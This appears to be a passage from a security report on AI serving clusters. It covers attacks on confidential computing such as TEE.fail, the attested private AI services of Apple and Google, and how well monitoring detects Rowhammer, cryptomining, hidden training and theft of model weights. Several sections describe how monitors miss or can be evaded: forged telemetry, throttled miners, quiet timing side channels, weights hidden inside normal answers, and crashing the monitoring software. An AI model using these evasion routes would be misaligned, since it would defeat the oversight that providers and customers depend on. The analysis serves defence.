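An outsider who takes over a serving engine inside the protected virtual machine can read decrypted prompts and weights, just as on an ordinary server. Gu and colleagues note that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Customers of a model service share one engine, so encrypting its memory does not separate them from one another or prevent prefix-cache timing attacks.

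AI agents create another gap because they send data to databases and other tools. Forough and colleagues warn that these systems are often outside the protected area, where the provider may be able to read what the agent sends.

Encryption also leaves the timing and amount of traffic visible. Someone who controls the host might be able to estimate the length of an answer from when the virtual machine communicates with its GPU. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, which removes one source of such leaks, but contention for shared parts of the host can still reveal activity.

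The provider can still switch off the machine or disconnect its network. NVIDIA explicitly excludes such denial of service from its protection, so customers need backups and a contract that covers outages.

### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needed administrator control of the host's operating system and physical access to the server, to insert a device between a memory module and its socket. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

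The attack worked because the CPUs' memory encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data encrypted with the same key always produces the same result. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies this as the root cause of TEE.fail and two other physical attacks. The researchers couldn't read the memory directly, but they could recognise repeated values. They worked out a program's secret key by watching these values while the program signed data.

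On Intel machines, researchers extracted the key that signs attestation reports. On AMD machines, they recovered a signing key from software running inside a protected virtual machine.

The stolen Intel key also undermined trust in NVIDIA's protection, although the researchers extracted no key from a GPU. An attacker with the Intel key can sign a false report for an ordinary virtual machine. The GPU's own report may be genuine, so a customer who checked both reports would see nothing wrong. But the administrator can read the virtual machine's memory, including the keys to the GPU's traffic.

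Intel, AMD and NVIDIA replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attacks that their products are designed to resist. NVIDIA's answer is weak because Nertney and Mandakolathur had written two months earlier that confidential mode should protect against "basic physical attacks", such as devices that tap DDR memory. NVIDIA relies on the CPU's maker for that part of the protection, but its customers need the whole system to be secure.

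A customer who only rents a machine remotely can't carry out this attack. Technicians at a data centre could, and many customers buy confidential computing to avoid relying on the provider's staff. An attacker could also buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to sign reports for machines elsewhere. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular machines in a data centre whose physical security they trust.

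### Apple's and Google's private AI services

Few people who use an AI service will check an attestation report themselves, but Apple and Google run services in which software on the user's device checks it automatically.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It built the first servers with its own chips and gave them a reduced operating system without remote login. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attestation shows they run software listed in a public log can decrypt it. According to Apple, the servers delete the request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple's servers.

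Outside researchers can download the server software listed in the log and run it in a test environment on a Mac to look for flaws. Apple has also published the source code of some security components and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Researchers can't inspect the servers themselves, so they have to trust Apple's hardware to correctly identify the software they are running.

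Google launched Private AI Compute, the TPU service that NCC Group reviewed, in November 2025 to run its Gemini models. The user's device checks an attestation report from the service before sending data over an encrypted connection. Its servers also check one another before passing on a request. The ordinary servers use AMD's memory encryption. Outside companies run relays that hide users' IP addresses.

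At launch, independent researchers could read Google's technical description and NCC Group's review. Google does not appear to have let them download a copy of its server software, as Apple did with its own, so they had much less to test. NCC Group concluded that the design strongly limited what outsiders and individual employees could do, but users still had to trust Google as an organisation.

The same limit applies to Apple. Each company designs much of the hardware, writes the software and runs the servers, so users have no independent party to rely on if the company decides to collect their data. Apple's public log would make it easier to detect server software altered for this purpose, because Apple's devices are designed to refuse servers running unlisted software. Apple could get around that check if it also secretly altered the devices.

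## What can monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

Isolation and encryption sometimes fail, so providers also monitor their clusters for signs of an attack. Each type of record they collect can reveal some attacks but misses others.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and system calls on the host | Code running where it shouldn't, such as a command shell started by a serving engine | Anything that happens only on the GPU |
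| Memory-error counters | Rowhammer on a card with ECC on | Rowhammer with ECC off, and triple flips that ECC logs as repairs |
| GPU use and power | Steady heavy load from mining, or training on machines that should only answer requests | Light or brief misuse |
| Network connections | Contact with a mining service or an attacker's server | Data sent through a service the machine normally uses |
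| Volume of outgoing data | Copying of model weights | Theft of a password or a single prompt |

### Processes and system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. A serving engine makes much the same calls all day, so it stands out if it starts a command shell or opens a file of passwords. Monitoring system calls can therefore expose a pickle attack or an intruder trying to escape a container.

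The Linux feature eBPF lets administrators add small monitoring programs to the kernel without rewriting it. The research review *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026) describes a tool that uses eBPF to record what each container does. The tool was about as fast and secure as the best existing audit systems.

An intruder who takes over the kernel can falsify these records, so a provider should copy them to another machine immediately. The records also reveal little about the GPU. *gpu_ext* (2025), which proposes extending eBPF to GPUs, explains that host monitoring misses important events on the device. A tenant's system calls may look much the same whether their GPU program trains a model or runs a Rowhammer attack.

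### Memory errors

On a card with ECC, each repaired error adds one to a counter, and an uncorrectable error stops the GPU. One such error may just mean the memory is failing. Several in a day, all while the same tenant is using the card, would be good reason to suspect hammering. GPUThor caused about one an hour on an A6000, so a provider that linked errors to tenants could probably spot the attack within a day.

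The provider has to notice the attack while the attacker is still searching for weak cells. The takeover can finish in the about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops, so a monitor that reads the error counters once a second is too slow to prevent it. Lin and colleagues also point out that any user can read the count of repaired errors, so an attacker can use it to check whether the hammering is working.

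There appears to be no published measurement of how reliably these counters distinguish hammering from failing memory.

### GPU use and power

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) recorded an L40S GPU's power, temperature and activity ten times a second during six workloads. Training and hammering both kept the processing units almost fully busy, but training used 349 watts and hammering only 237, because the hammering program spent much of its time waiting for memory. The error counters stayed at zero throughout, so a monitor that checked only for errors would have missed the hammering.

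The other results are less convincing. The simulated cryptocurrency miner ran the same calculation as the training workload, but the GPU's readings showed 0% use and a quarter of the training workload's power, whereas a real miner normally keeps the GPU busy.

Benda and colleagues imitated the theft of weights with a program that repeatedly copied 1 gigabyte from the GPU to the host. The transfer rate reported by the GPU averaged 603 kilobytes per second. At that rate, not even one copy would have finished in the five-minute run, so the reading must have missed most of the traffic. It was also slightly lower than the reading for ordinary inference. They do not give detection or false-alarm rates.

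*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports how well monitoring can help regulators and cloud providers detect secret model training, which is a different problem from detecting attacks on a cluster. Its classifier uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It was right 98.2% of the time on data from 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, but was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of disguised training.

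A provider whose machines only answer requests could use such a classifier to catch an intruder training a model on them. It wouldn't identify cryptocurrency mining, because it groups mining with other work that isn't training. An intruder who controls the host might also be able to forge the readings the classifier depends on.

### How well detectors find attacks

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of attacks on GPU programs. The system records a GPU's performance counters while a trusted program runs normally, then compares later runs with that recording. It raises an alarm after four poor matches in a row. The team tested it on a V100 and an RTX 4060, with 100 normal runs and 100 attacked runs of each program.

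ShadowScope needs a recording of every program it checks. That may suit a company that runs the same model every day, but a provider can't record programs it has never seen. False alarms were most common with short programs, which gave the system few readings to compare, and the rate reached 25% for one sorting program.

To detect mining, *CryptoCatch* (2026) looks for suspicious network traffic and then contacts the destination to check whether it responds like a mining service. This check reduced false alarms to below 5%, compared with an industry average of about 30%. *CryptoGuard* (2025) looks at system calls. It reports that an older method, which flagged any process using more than 10% of the CPU, detected at most 81.2% of a common miner's runs. Methods based on CPU use can miss a miner that deliberately slows down, as the attackers' software did on the Ray clusters. These tests covered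 miners that use the CPU, so they provide little evidence about detecting mining on GPUs.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) found no public dataset of cryptocurrency mining in clouds, so they tested six standard classifiers on two substitutes. One contains traffic between household and other connected devices, and the other contains older network attacks.

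The table gives the share of attacks (or training runs) that each detector found and the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flagged.

| Study | Target | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almusaddar and colleagues | Memory overflow in a GPU program | 96% | 9% |
| Almusaddar and colleagues | Skipped parts of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Almusaddar and colleagues | Rowhammer | About 100% | 4% |
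| Almusaddar and colleagues | Deliberate slowing of GPU memory | 100% | 4% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Hidden training | 98.9% | 3.1% |
| Chakravorty and Elsayed | Attacks on connected devices, five of the six classifiers | 97% | 4% |
| Chakravorty and Elsayed | Network attacks, some of unfamiliar types | 61% to 68% | 2% to 3% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, most alarms can be false, because most activity is harmless. The device data contained about 104,000 harmless events and 3,000 attacks. Five of the classifiers flagged about 2,900 of the attacks but also about 3,900 harmless events, so 57% of their alarms were false. Real attacks on a GPU cluster are probably much rarer. If a provider checked 100,000 program runs a day and one was an attack, a 4% rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day.

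Published accuracy can also depend on the timing and types of attacks in the data. One classifier scored 99.996% on the device data when it could see the time of each event, because the attacks were clustered in time. On the network data, accuracy fell from above 99.5% to between 77% and 80% when the test included new types of attack.

### A program that only measures time

A tenant can time their own memory reads without causing memory errors or needing to contact an outside server, so the GPU's readings look like normal use.

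*eACGM* (2025), a study of performance problems, used ordinary GPU readings to detect when several processes were competing for a GPU, with only 65% accuracy. Even a perfect detector wouldn't identify a spy, because all tenants who share a GPU compete for it.

There appears to be no published detection rate for this kind of spying on GPUs. Almusaddar and colleagues include side channels among the threats they consider, but none of their four tests covers one. A provider could look for programs that repeat the same tiny task for hours, though some performance tests do that too. Some attacks are easier to notice, such as the heavy probing in *PolicySniff*, which tripled the victim's response time. Separating tenants is a better defence against quieter attacks than trying to detect them.

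### Limits on outgoing data

A provider can limit how much an intruder steals even if it doesn't detect the theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

Suppose a model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and the cluster can send out 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the weights out would take at least 140 days, even if the intruder used the whole allowance. If customers' answers took up 0.9 gigabytes a day, copying the weights would take 1,400 days.

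The intruder could compress the weights first, a risk that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines. At 4 bits per parameter, the theft would take 35 days. The limit therefore gives defenders more time, but they still have to find the intruder. The first ShadowRay campaign went unreported for longer than it would take to copy even the uncompressed weights.

The same limit gives small secrets almost no protection. One gigabyte a day is about 11,600 bytes per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key (32 bytes) could leave in under 3 milliseconds, and a 1,000-word prompt (about 6,000 bytes) in about half a second. An intruder could send out more than 160,000 such prompts a day without exceeding the limit.

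The limit must also be high enough for the service to send customers their answers. If an average answer is 3,000 bytes, 1 gigabyte holds about 330,000 answers, which is too few for a popular service. Compression can help because text shrinks much more than weights do. Services that produce images or video must send far more data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable models, recommends these limits only when the weights are much larger than the output the service has to send. It also recommends enforcing them in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise them.

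*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that the limit must cover every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights. Otherwise an intruder with a stolen storage key could download a backup copy from a location the limit doesn't cover.

An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the model's output for this and letting a message leave only if it answers a customer's request.

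### Monitoring software as a target

Monitoring software can itself have flaws. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter collects readings from a host's GPUs and publishes them on a web page for the provider's monitoring system. Markovic's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reported in October that outsiders could crash the exporter without logging in, by sending enough requests at once to its debugging pages. NVIDIA had published the flaw (CVE-2026-47483, severity 8.2) on 28 July. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions up to 4.8.2 as affected and says an update came out the same day.

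Researchers at Lava, who found the flaw, scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026. They found more than 2,000 servers, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, that publicly exposed readings from over 12,000 GPUs. About a quarter of the servers, roughly 500, also exposed the debugging pages, which left them open to the crash. The researchers reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official container, having first suspected that operators had set up the software badly.

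An outsider didn't have to crash anything to learn each GPU's model, how busy it was and whether it had memory errors. A crash would then stop the provider from seeing the same information, so providers should treat missing readings as a warning. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for hardware faults, some of which may show up as gaps in the data before any reading looks abnormal.

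AMD's equivalent software had a flaw that could let an outsider change a GPU's configuration without logging in (CVE-2026-0481). AMD says the flaw affected only one installation method, and that the firewalls common in data centres greatly reduce the risk. But the Lava scans show that some operators leave such software open to the internet.

Servers also have a management processor that works independently of the main operating system. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that nearly 25,000 of the exposed processors revealed data derived from passwords before login. Many standard security tools can't reach an intruder who gets into one of these processors.

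### What confidential computing hides from the provider

Confidential computing prevents the provider from reading a customer's data, but it also makes intruders harder for the provider to detect, because the host can't inspect processes inside the protected virtual machine.

NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode, which rules out a system like ShadowScope. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the remaining management connections give only "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". It is unclear whether this includes all the readings Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs.

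The provider can still measure a server's power use from outside and see which addresses the virtual machine contacts. It can also limit outgoing data, because counting bytes doesn't require reading them.

Even without encryption, detailed monitoring can reduce privacy. The performance counters that help a provider detect an attack can also help a neighbouring tenant spy, and Almusaddar and colleagues note that operators often disable them for this reason. A provider can reduce the risk by blocking tenants from reading the counters while letting its own monitoring system read them.

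Customers who use confidential computing have to do much of the monitoring themselves, inside the virtual machine. An intruder who takes over that machine can falsify its records, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a tamper-proof log. Customers should therefore send the records immediately to a separate machine that they control.
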